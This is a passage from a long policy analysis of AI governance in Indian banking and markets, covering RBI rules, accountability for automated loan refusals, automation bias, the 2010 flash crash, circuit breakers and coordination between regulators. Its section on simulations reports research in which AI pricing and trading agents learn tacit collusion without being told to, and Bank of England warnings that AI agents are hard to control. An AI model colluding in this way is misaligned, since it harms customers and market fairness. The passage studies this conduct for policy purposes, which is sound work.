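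Sitharaman's demand that safeguards develop as quickly as the risks could become a measurable standard. The RBI could ask every bank how many hours it took in October to find and fix its copies of PHP, then focus first on the slowest banks.

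## Who answers for an AI decision in a bank

Sitharaman's demand that responsibility "must remain human and institutional" restated what RBI officials had been telling banks for a year. T. Rabi Sankar, an RBI deputy governor, said in his keynote at the October 2025 Fest that "AI can inform decisions, but it cannot own them" (Sankar, 2025, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). In April 2026, Swaminathan J, another deputy governor, came even closer to her wording when he told university students that AI may support decisions but "accountability must remain with humans and institutions" (Swaminathan, 2026, *AI in finance*). In August, Malhotra told bankers that final accountability would rest with the bank, not the algorithm (as reported in Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*).

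Nobody in Indian finance seems to disagree with the principle, but it is harder to say what a customer can do with it when a bank's software gets something wrong. The fullest Indian answer is RBI's *FREE-AI Committee Report*, published on 13 August 2025, thirteen months before the speech. FREE-AI stands for "Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence". Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired the eight-member committee.

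### What the RBI found in 2025

Between February and May 2025, the RBI surveyed 612 banks, non-bank lenders and other institutions that together held close to 90 per cent of the sector's assets. Of these, 127, or 20.8 per cent, were using or developing AI. The smallest urban co-operative banks reported no use, while 27 per cent of the 171 non-bank lenders used it in some form. Each institution counts equally in these percentages, whether it is a tiny co-operative or State Bank of India. Large banks had adopted more AI, so probably well over a fifth of borrowers had a lender that used it.

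The institutions listed 583 AI applications in use or under development. Customer support was the most common purpose, at 15.6 per cent. Credit underwriting, or deciding whom to lend to and on what terms, made up 13.7 per cent, about 80 applications. Most of the models were simple or moderately complex.

The survey also covered the controls at the 127 institutions with AI:

| Control | Share of institutions |
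|---|---|
| Periodic retraining of models | 37% |
| Checks for bias and fairness, during development only | 35% |
| A person involved in the decision | 28% |
| Monitoring for changes in the data or the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Audit logs | 18% |
| Tools that help to interpret a model's output | 15% |
| Real-time performance monitoring | 14% |
| Regular audits | 14% |
| Procedures for reducing bias | 10% |

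The audit log figure, about 23 institutions, is the most worrying for a customer with a complaint. Without a log, a bank may be unable to establish months later why its software refused a loan. The 28 per cent for human involvement is harder to interpret, because many of these applications were chatbots or sales tools with no decision to review. The institutions were answering their own supervisor, so they had little reason to understate their controls. But the survey is now a year and a half old, and both the use of AI and the controls have probably grown since.

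Only about a third of respondents, mainly large banks, had any board-level framework for overseeing AI, and a quarter had a formal process for dealing with AI failures. At least as of 2025, there was therefore good evidence for Sitharaman's complaint that boards leave AI to their technology teams.

### The committee's principles and recommendations

The committee set out seven principles, which it called sutras, from the Sanskrit for "thread":

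1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People first: humans keep the final authority and can override AI.
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity.
5. Accountability: whoever deploys an AI system answers for its decisions, however autonomous it is.
6. Understandable by design: the institution must understand the outcomes its AI produces.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability.

From these the committee derived 26 recommendations, half to promote innovation and half to reduce risk. It wanted every regulated entity to have a board-approved AI policy that classed each use as low, medium or high risk. Summarising documents would be low-risk, a customer chatbot medium-risk, and credit underwriting or any system that moves customers' money by itself high-risk. Sitharaman called for more scrutiny of higher-risk uses. Reports of her speech include no list of such uses, but the committee had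 already provided one.

The committee put fraud detection in the medium-risk class, on the assumption that AI gives only preliminary assistance. That looks too lenient for software that freezes accounts by itself. A mistaken freeze can do a family serious harm, so a bank should probably treat such software as high-risk.

For medium- and high-risk uses, the committee wanted human oversight and regular "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system fail. Internal auditors would check AI in proportion to its risk, and outside auditors would examine the high-risk systems. Banks would tell customers when they were dealing with AI, let them switch to a person, and describe their AI safeguards and complaints in their annual reports.

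The committee proposed that a bank compensate customers for any loss, whatever precautions it had taken. But if the bank had followed the safeguards, the RBI would normally let it correct a first failure before considering a penalty. The committee proposed similar leniency for banks that report AI incidents promptly and fully. Its reasoning is sound up to a point, since a bank that expects punishment for every error will hide its errors or cripple its software. But even a first failure can affect many people. Swaminathan pointed out that a poor judgement in one office used to affect a limited number of accounts, whereas a flawed model can affect decisions about millions of customers.

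### Which rules bind a bank

The committee could only advise. According to the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, the RBI took up many of the committee's ideas in a 24 June 2026 draft on "model risk", the risk that a model's errors or misuse cause harm (DSCI, 2026). The RBI invited comments until 24 July (RBI, 2026) and issued the final version on 3 December (EconoTimes, *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*). Sitharaman gave her speech after the draft was released but before the final version came out.

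Under the final guidance, banks remain accountable for the outcomes of every model they use, including those they buy. They should arrange their own independent validation that a model works as intended, even if the supplier has certified it. The board's risk committee should approve high-risk models, and staff should be able to override, suspend or deactivate AI systems.

RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the June draft, sets out what banks "should" do, and the RBI's binding Directions override it wherever the two conflict. An RBI inspector can still ask a bank why it ignored the guidance, but a customer would have trouble enforcing it. EconoTimes reported that further AI requirements may follow, with no timetable.

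Older rules that do bind banks partly cover responsibility for AI decisions. The RBI committee found that under these rules a bank remains liable for functions it outsources, digital lenders must be able to audit how they assess borrowers, and banks need a complaints procedure. The RBI did not write any of these rules with AI in mind. Its amended directions on bank boards, in force since 1 October 2026, are meant to give directors more time for strategy and risk, according to *RBI directs bank boards to sharpen strategic focus, effective Oct 2026* (Anupreksha Jain, 2026). A board could use that time to learn about the AI its bank uses.

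SEBI added a binding rule specifically on AI to its regulations on intermediaries in February 2025. Pandey was describing this rule when he said in August 2026 that firms remain responsible for their AI tools. A firm under SEBI's supervision that uses AI is solely responsible for the privacy and security of investors' data, for the output it relies on, and for complying with the law. The rule applies whether the firm built or bought the tool, and no matter how little the firm uses it.

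SEBI's short rule binds securities firms and would help an investor whose broker blamed a supplier for bad automated advice. It does not entitle that investor to an explanation or a human reviewer, and it does not cover bank lending. The guidance for banks is longer but mostly not binding.

### The speech's demands against the rules

The table sets what Sitharaman asked for, as reported by The Hitavada, against the RBI's texts.

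| Demand | Closest provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boards know where AI is in use | An inventory of models, which the committee wanted updated every six months | Advised |
| Boards know which decisions it influences | A record of each model's purpose and risk; approval of high-risk models by a board committee | Advised |
| Boards know what data it relies on | Data checks during validation; a board-level data committee | Advised; the data committee was in a July 2026 draft |
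| Boards know what could go wrong | Stress tests and fallback plans | Advised |
| Scrutiny before and after deployment | Independent validation at both stages | Advised |
| Review | People who can override or suspend the system | Advised |
| Explanation | Written reasons for refusing a loan; explainable AI output | In the general lending code; advised for AI |
| Appeal | A complaints procedure that covers AI | The procedure is required; a fresh decision by another person is absent |

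The provisions on scrutiny are the most developed. Under the June draft, a model is any system whose output shapes business decisions, and even a spreadsheet counts if it sets the interest rate on loans. So a bank can't avoid the guidance by calling its AI a "tool". The bank should also validate a model again after any material change.

The committee found that most institutions could not trace where their data came from. In July, the RBI proposed that each regulated entity set up a board-level Data Governance Committee and keep a "single source of truth" for its data, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). This would help directors find out what data a model relies on.

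The RBI's draft guidance lets a bank use a model it cannot fully explain if the bank adds other controls, such as more testing or limits on use, although DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) calls explainability "a hard requirement". This compromise is defensible for a model that predicts how much cash a branch will need, but poor for one that refuses loans, because extra testing does not give the applicant a reason for the refusal.

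The largest gap is in appeals, because neither the committee's recommendations nor the June draft gives a refused applicant the right to have a different person decide the application again. The committee recommended that customers be able to take a problem with AI to a human representative, and under the draft a bank's complaints procedure should cover its models.

### A refused loan

An invented case shows how the rules work together. Asha, a tailor in Nashik, applies to a bank for a loan of ₹3 lakh (₹300,000) to buy sewing machines. The bank has bought a credit model from a software company and runs it on its own computers. The model uses her account records to produce a score between 300 and 900, and the bank automatically refuses anyone below 650. Asha scores 631, mainly because she received no payments for two months while her shop was closed for repairs after a flood.

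The bank, not the model's supplier, refused Asha the loan. It chose the model, set the limit at 650 and let the software send refusals without human approval. With the same model and a limit of 630, she would have got the loan. The supplier is responsible to the bank for providing a model that works as promised.

If the bank had instead hired an outside platform to assess applicants, the RBI committee would class this as outsourcing. The bank would still be liable, although the committee found that outsourcing agreements did not explicitly cover AI. Sitharaman's warning about technology platforms, reported by Prokerala, applies directly to such a bank.

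Explaining the refusal takes knowledge from several parties. The supplier knows how the model weighs gaps in income, the bank knows why it chose 650, and only Asha knows about the flood. Under the June draft, the bank's contract should give it enough technical documentation to understand and test the model, and the right to audit it. If the supplier keeps too much secret, the bank should consider limiting how it uses the model.

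The RBI's fair practices code for lenders, which is much older than these models, already requires banks to give the main reasons for a refusal in writing. Asha could do nothing with "Your score was too low", but she can answer "Your account shows no income in June and July" with a photograph of the flooded shop. Software can estimate how much each piece of information raised or lowered a score, but only 15 per cent of the institutions with AI used such tools in 2025. Swaminathan said that a bank can't defend a decision that seriously affects someone's economic life by saying "the machine decided".

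Asha would first complain to the bank. If it rejected her complaint or did not reply, she could go to the RBI's ombudsman for free. But the 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded disputes about a lender's commercial judgement, and the bank would probably argue that refusing a risky borrower is such a judgement. She would have a better chance complaining that the bank gave her no proper reason or ignored her evidence than complaining that it should have lent her the money.

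Under the committee's approach, the bank would pay for any loss and could then try to recover the money from its supplier. But it would be difficult to prove that the model was wrong. Suppose a score of 631 means that 12 per cent of similar borrowers fail to repay. Asha would very likely have repaid, but the model's estimate might still be accurate. The bank will never find out whether she would have repaid, because it didn't lend to her.

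Such errors become visible only when many applicants are compared. The bank could lend to a random sample of people just below the limit and see how many repay. If it found that the model wrongly penalises people whose businesses closed after a flood, it would have good evidence in favour of Asha and everyone else in her position.

Suppose there were 4,000 of them, and each borrowed ₹3 lakh elsewhere for a year at 24 per cent interest instead of 14. Each would have paid ₹30,000 extra, for a total of ₹12 crore (₹120 million). If only one in a hundred complained, the bank would pay ₹12 lakh (₹1.2 million) and would have little financial reason to fix the model. The committee wanted compensation for any customer harmed by an AI incident. That should include customers who never complained, but someone at the bank would have to identify them.

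### Do people correct AI or approve it?

A loan officer who looked at Asha's file before the refusal went out might have asked about the two missing months. Research on whether officers actually do this has had discouraging results.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the closest experiment to Asha's case. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still had an effect. No real borrower's money was at stake,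 and Indian loan officers may behave differently, but the result suggests that a bank gains more by fixing a biased model than by having someone review its recommendations.

Expertise only partly protects people against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

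People can also do harm by overruling a model that is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI. A reviewer who has information the model lacks, such as why a shop was closed, will therefore add much more than one who looks at the same numbers as the model.

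A bank officer who suspects that the model is wrong about Asha also has a good reason to let the model's refusal stand. Overriding it is a personal risk, because everyone will know if she defaults, but there is almost no risk in leaving a wrong refusal in place, since nobody sees that the loan would have been repaid.

The RBI is aware of some of this. Its December guidance, according to EconoTimes, states that reviews of AI decisions should address automation bias, excessive reliance on automated results and "decision fatigue". In its June draft, the RBI also called for a way to shut down any AI model immediately if it produces harmful results, as described in Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Such a switch is useful when a model fails conspicuously, but it would not have helped Asha, because her refusal looked like thousands of correct ones.

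### The reviewer who takes the blame

Some critics think a human reviewer can make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined "moral crumple zone", in an article of that name, for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a bank's loan officer would absorb the blame and protect the people who chose the model.

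An officer who has to review 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If Asha's complaint succeeds, the file will show the officer's name and a ticked "reviewed" box, but not the managers who set the workload. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable.

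Sitharaman's use of the word "institutional" offers a partial answer. Under the RBI's guidance, the bank is accountable for the model's outcomes whether or not an officer approved them, so it can't reduce what it owes Asha by citing the officer's approval. But that principle doesn't stop the bank from compensating her and then dismissing the officer.

The objection to human review applies only to reviewers who lack time, information or authority, and a bank can test whether its own reviewers have them. It could slip refusals it knows to be wrong into their normal work and count how many they catch. If they catch 5 out of 100, the review is a formality and the bank should stop presenting it as a safeguard. The committee suggested having people check a sample of AI decisions, perhaps 1 per cent, to detect models that had deteriorated unnoticed. Checking 1 per cent of decisions carefully may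 well find more errors than glancing at all of them.

Green proposes requiring institutions to show that a system and its human oversight work before they use them. This seems right for high-risk uses such as lending. A bank would need evidence that its oversight works, and could not simply assign someone to do it.

### Innovation over restraint

The committee's third principle is that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", which is in tension with a speech about AI going rogue. The committee also suggested that the RBI consider an initial fund of ₹5,000 crore (₹50 billion), partly for shared data and computing power. Its members and the people and firms it lists as consulted include many banks, fintech companies and technology suppliers, but no consumer organisation.

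Still, much of what Sitharaman told bankers resembled the same report. The RBI committee had called AI a double-edged sword for cybersecurity and warned that institutions that did not adopt it could fall behind. It had also described innovation and safety as complementary, and Sitharaman called efficiency and safety "mutually reinforcing". Her speech was darker mostly because of her remarks about AI laboratories, which the RBI does not supervise.

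There is also a good argument for the committee's preference, because restraint harms people too. A month before the speech, Malhotra said that AI can approve loans humans would have turned down, and that banks should see it "not merely as a risk to be contained", according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. A traditional loan officer might have refused Asha immediately because she had no collateral. If caution keeps banks from using a model that would accept many people like her, those people go without loans and never learn that a model could have helped them.

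The two positions differ most when nobody knows whether a system is safe. The committee's principle favours going ahead, while Sitharaman's demand that somebody demonstrate the safeguards favours waiting for evidence. However, she directed that demand at the AI industry and did not tell banks to stop.

This difference could matter most for small loans. The committee wanted lighter compliance for AI used to lend to people outside the banking system, for example in loans below ₹1 lakh, because full validation may cost more than such loans can earn. But a refusal that is trivial to the bank can leave a street vendor without stock to sell next month. Under Sitharaman's standard, the amount of review and explanation the vendor gets should depend on how serious the consequences are. A bank could do less paperwork on these models and still give every refused applicant a specific reason and a phone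 number that a person answers.

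## Systemic risk and circuit breakers

Sitharaman wanted AI to make finance more efficient "without bringing new forms of systemic fragility", according to Business Standard. A financial system is fragile in this sense if it can break down while every firm's own controls are working. The best-documented example is the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered in just over half an hour. It predates today's AI by more than a decade, and the trading programs involved followed fixed rules that people had written.

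### The flash crash

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m. that day, with markets already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

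The company left the sale to a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had earlier sold as many contracts using human traders and programs that did consider price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon sold the contracts, often to each other. In 14 seconds shortly before the low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The mutual fund's program counted all these trades as volume. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute would be to sell 1,800. If the fast traders then traded contracts among themselves until volume reached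 60,000 a minute, the target would rise to 5,400, although no new buyer had arrived.

Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $57 million and under 1 per cent of that morning's level. The program still had some $2.2 billion to sell.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard trips when a cascade of orders would push the price outside a permitted range. For the E-mini, that range was 6 index points, or roughly half a per cent, in either direction. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices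 stabilised and began to rise, and by 3:08 p.m. the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on the selling having stopped. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, though one episode is not enough to prove that.

It also protected only the E-mini. Many small investors had left standing orders to sell their shares if the price fell, and these orders went through when almost nobody was buying. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices.

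Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Together with the slower market makers, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of what the mutual fund wanted to sell. A supervisor who inspected only one of these firms that afternoon would have found its software trading as usual.

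The official report does not settle who was to blame. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, or placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. His case adds another seller to the explanation of the crash but does not change the part about feedback between the programs.

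### How AI could recreate it

If ten banks each build their own model for approving payments, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing badly on a given day, all ten will practically never fail together. If they all buy the same model, they will fail together on one day in a hundred. The risk at each bank is 1 per cent either way, so inspectors who examined each bank separately would find no difference. Swaminathan was referring to this problem when he told students that with similar models, common data and few vendors, "individual vulnerabilities can become correlated vulnerabilities".

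The shared model may still be the better choice. A specialist supplier can do more testing than a small bank. If it cuts the chance of failure to 0.1 per cent, each bank's customers will face failures on a tenth as many days, but no other bank will be able to take over on those days.

Small Indian banks have already had a similar disruption that did not involve AI. In July 2024, a ransomware attack hit C-Edge Technologies, which supplied banking software to many of them. NPCI disconnected the company from its payment systems to contain the damage. Reuters reported that this cut off customers of about 300 banks, which together handled only around 0.5 per cent of India's payments. NPCI reconnected them a day later. A supplier to the largest banks would be much harder to disconnect.

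Even without a common supplier, firms can also get into trouble together if they herd on the same news. Sankar warned the 2025 Fest that widespread use of AI trading models could encourage herding and make prices more volatile. People and simpler programs already herd. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. When some of them cut back, they seem to have helped push up French borrowing costs, although little of the trouble spread to other markets. AI could make similar strategies more common if the funds' models learn from the same data.

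Speed would then leave less time to correct a mistake. Suppose a million savers each have an AI agent that moves their money to the safest bank with the best interest rate. At nine in the evening, a false rumour spreads that one bank is short of cash, and each agent sensibly moves its owner's savings. By the time the bank's managers have gathered on a call, the withdrawals may have caused the shortage. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, raised this possibility in November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee thinks agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each one works as designed.

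The committee does not think this is about to happen, because it considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. In a survey that the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80 per cent of firms that answered in full said they used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 per cent used agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy". Only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they don't measure how much of the market such agents move.

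Indian finance is probably further from the danger, since most of the models the RBI found in 2025 were simple or moderately complex. But adoption can change quickly. The Bank of England told Parliament in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that it expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", as firms used more advanced AI. By November it was citing recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to control. It treats this problem separately from the AI investment boom, which also worries the FSDC.

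The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies, has responded with 12 practices for responsible adoption. They cover areas that include management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. A firm can do all of these by itself, and the high-frequency traders of 2010 could have done them all without preventing that year's crash. To detect herding as it starts, a supervisor also needs to know which firms use which models and how those models behave under stress.

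### Experiments with artificial traders

The Bank of England has begun using simulations to look for herding that could deepen a sell-off. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank was planning such tests and had rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. One project, Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The Bank runs it with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks.

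The most reassuring experiment is in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee. They had language models play a game that earlier researchers had played with finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each player in turn gets a private hint, which is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier players did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The price already reflects the earlier trades, so a player who ignores the hint and copies the others makes a mistake.

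The models made rational choices in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the professionals. They mostly relied on their own hints and seldom copied others. The economists could get them to herd by telling them to maximise profit in a version of the game where copying others is profitable.

This is good evidence that language models imitate less than people do, but funds can also all sell at once without imitating each other. If fifty funds give the same model the same news story, each copy can ignore the others and they will all still sell. The game didn't test this because every player had a different hint. To test it, researchers would have to give the players the same information and vary how many of them use the same model.

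Other experiments concern collusion, in which competitors compete less to keep their profits high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) describes the best-known one, in which two simple learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program tried prices, recorded the profit and gradually favoured the prices that had earned the most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still made 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, the other cut too for a while, and then both raised their prices again. With four programs, the share fell to 56 per cent.

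*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, reports similar behaviour in a simulated financial market. Programs with useful information about an asset learned to trade on it less aggressively than competitors normally would. Some held back because aggressive trading set off retaliation. Others had lost money on bold trades early on, through bad luck, and never tried them again. In both cases, prices reflected less information and the market became less liquid, so trades moved the price more. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning about collusion and liquidity in November.

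Collusion could make a rush to sell worse by leaving fewer willing buyers in the market, so that a large sale does more damage.

None of these simulations can estimate how likely a crash is. The pricing programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle into a stable pricing pattern. No firm would let a program experiment with real money for that long, though it could train one in a simulator first. The learning programs are also much simpler than language models, so the two lines of research do not contradict each other. The players in each game trade a single product or asset without borrowed money. A real fund that has borrowed may have to sell when prices fall, regardless of its model's output, and the selling can spread to other markets, as it did in 2010.

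### How India halts its stock market

India's exchanges stop all trading in shares, and in contracts based on shares, when either main index, the Nifty 50 or the Sensex, rises or falls far enough from the previous day's close. SEBI sets the thresholds, and the length of the halt depends on the time of day.

| Move in the index | Before 1:00 p.m. | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | From 2:30 p.m. |
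|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | No halt |
| 15% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 45 minutes | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |
| 20% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

After a temporary halt, trading restarts with an auction. Individual shares have price limits of their own.

The market hit the 10 per cent threshold twice in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 13 March it fell by a tenth within minutes of opening. Trading stopped for 45 minutes, and the Sensex then recovered to close 4 per cent up. On 23 March trading stopped for 45 minutes again, but the market kept falling and closed 13 per cent down. The first pause gave panicked sellers time to reconsider, but by the second the country was going into lockdown and they had good reason to sell.

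An earlier case is closer to what could go wrong with AI. On 5 October 2012 the broker Emkay sent mistaken sell orders worth more than ₹650 crore (₹6.5 billion) to the National Stock Exchange. The Nifty fell by more than 15 per cent before the exchange stopped trading, although the limit was 10 per cent. SEBI later told exchanges to recalculate the index and check the limits after every trade. A circuit breaker works only if the exchange measures the index quickly enough, and an AI agent can place many orders between two checks.

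The flash crash would not have triggered these halts. The Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent down at its worst, short of India's first threshold of 10 per cent, and under India's rules even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. India's thresholds suit a panic among human traders, who can use 45 minutes to read the news and think. A halt meant to stop trading programs has to start much earlier, as Chicago's did, but it can also be much shorter.

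### A circuit breaker for loans and payments

Sitharaman's request for circuit breakers covered AI in finance generally, and most Indians encounter AI when they apply for a loan or make a payment, not on a stock exchange. Price is the obvious thing to measure on an exchange, but lending has no equally convenient measure.

A lender could watch the share of applications that its model refuses. Suppose the model normally refuses 30 per cent, and the lender halts it on any day when the share goes above 35. At a bank with 10,000 applications a day, chance alone would almost never push the share that high, so a halt would mean something had changed. But if a fault raised refusals to 33 per cent, the model would keep running and refuse about 300 more people every day. At a small lender with 50 applications a day, chance alone would push the share above the limit on more than one day in five, and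 staff would soon ignore the halts. Each lender therefore needs a limit that fits its size, and small ones should probably count refusals over a week or a month.

A circuit breaker that tracks only refusals would also miss some failures. A model that approves everybody pleases applicants but can ruin the bank, and the unpaid loans appear only months later. A sudden rise in approvals should trip the breaker too, just as a 10 per cent rise in the Nifty stops trading.

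Payment software can measure failures, refusals and unusual flows within seconds, but deciding what to stop is harder. At August's rate of 9,000 payments a second, stopping all of UPI for ten minutes would block about 5.4 million payments worth some ₹680 crore. An investor who cannot sell for ten minutes usually loses little, but a family that cannot pay a hospital, or a shop that cannot take money at its busiest hour, may lose more. Poorer customers with no card or cash in reserve would suffer most. A circuit breaker for payments should therefore stop as little as possible, such as payments from one faulty supplier or large transfers to new recipients. Holding a single suspicious payment for an hour would stop even less, but it protects the customer rather than the system.

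Payments by AI agents would be another natural category to stop, if banks could recognise them. Setty's "know your agent" checks would let them do so. According to Business Quarter, British institutions will need to identify agents in a similar way. Without such checks, a bank could stop thousands of misbehaving agents only by stopping its customers' other payments as well.

Rate limits can contain a fault without halting the system. In April 2025 UPI broke down for several hours. NPCI found that banks' software had overloaded the system by repeatedly checking whether earlier payments had gone through. Delays led to more checks, which caused longer delays, much as high trading volume led to more trading in the flash crash. NPCI then limited how often banks and apps may send these checks. A similar cap on payments per minute would slow a runaway agent even before anyone understood the fault.

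Banks should not set all these limits themselves. A bank loses money and customers immediately from a false halt, but much of the damage from a failure that spreads falls on others, so a bank left to itself will tend to set its limits too loosely. Each bank knows its own customers best and could choose the limits for its own models, subject to RBI review. NPCI is better placed to set the limits for UPI because it can see all the banks' traffic and disconnect one participant, as it did with C-Edge. The RBI would have to decide when a fault in a shared model justifies action at several banks. Britain has not settled this either, though the Bank of England is considering emergency stops for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

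A halt can make a panic worse if people rush to get out before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide trading halts, triggered by falls of 5 and 7 per cent. Investors who feared being unable to sell seem to have rushed to do so before the limit was reached, and on the fourth day trading ended after less than half an hour. The authorities dropped the scheme that night. Savers, or their agents, might also empty their accounts if they expected a bank to freeze transfers.

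The "kill switch" that the RBI wants at each bank also depends on staff being able to take over. If twenty banks shut down the same faulty credit model on the same morning, they will all need loan officers, and a bank that has automated its lending may no longer have enough. The RBI could ask banks to rehearse a shutdown together. They would also have to practise switching the model back on, perhaps for a tenth of applications at first, with staff checking the results before it handles the rest.

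## Coordination between regulators and the question of an AI law

Sitharaman asked India's authorities for "a reliable mechanism for coordination", Prokerala reported. Six weeks later, on 23 October, the Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC), an existing coordination mechanism that she chairs, met in New Delhi.

### What the council can do

The government created the FSDC by executive order in 2010, two years after a committee led by the economist Raghuram Rajan recommended it. Its members include the Chief Economic Adviser and the heads of the RBI, SEBI and the insurance and pension regulators, according to Drishti IAS's *29th Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC)*, a guide for civil service candidates. A similar guide, Shankar IAS Parliament's *29th meeting of Financial Stability and Development Council FSDC*, adds that senior Finance Ministry officials are also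 members and that the council has no budget of its own.

The council has no statutory powers, so it cannot fine a bank or write a rule. If its members agree that customers must be able to switch off an AI agent immediately, the RBI has to add that requirement to its rules for banks, and SEBI to its rules for brokers. A regulator that does nothing will probably be questioned at the next meeting, but the council cannot penalise it.

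Indian regulators have clashed before. In April 2010 SEBI barred 14 life insurers from selling policies that invest customers' premiums in the markets unless they registered with it, and the insurance regulator told the insurers to keep selling them. The government ended the dispute that June with an ordinance in the insurance regulator's favour. It also set up a joint committee under the Finance Minister whose decisions bind the financial regulators. But this committee only decides which of them regulates a financial product, and it has no authority over the competition, data protection or cybersecurity bodies that Sitharaman also addressed.

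When Sitharaman asked for a reliable mechanism for coordination, India already had the FSDC, whose routine work goes to a sub-committee under the RBI governor. In August 2023 the sub-committee reviewed coordination between regulators, the work of several technical groups and the committees that do similar work in each state, according to RBI's *30th Meeting of the FSDC Sub-Committee* (2023). RBI's *31st meeting of the FSDC Sub Committee* lists the top civil servants of the IT and corporate affairs ministries among the officials at the next meeting.

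Cybersecurity was well represented in October. IANS's *FSDC reviews India's macro-financial stability amid rising global uncertainties* (2026) lists CERT-In's director general, Sanjay Bahl, and the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, among those present. Neither IANS nor Business Standard names anyone from the Competition Commission or the Data Protection Board, though both lists are incomplete. Sitharaman also heads the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, which is responsible for the Competition Commission, and the Data Protection Board comes under Krishnan's ministry. Both bodies could therefore hear about the discussion afterwards through their ministries, but a ministry cannot promise how an independent commission will decide a case.

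### The meeting of 23 October

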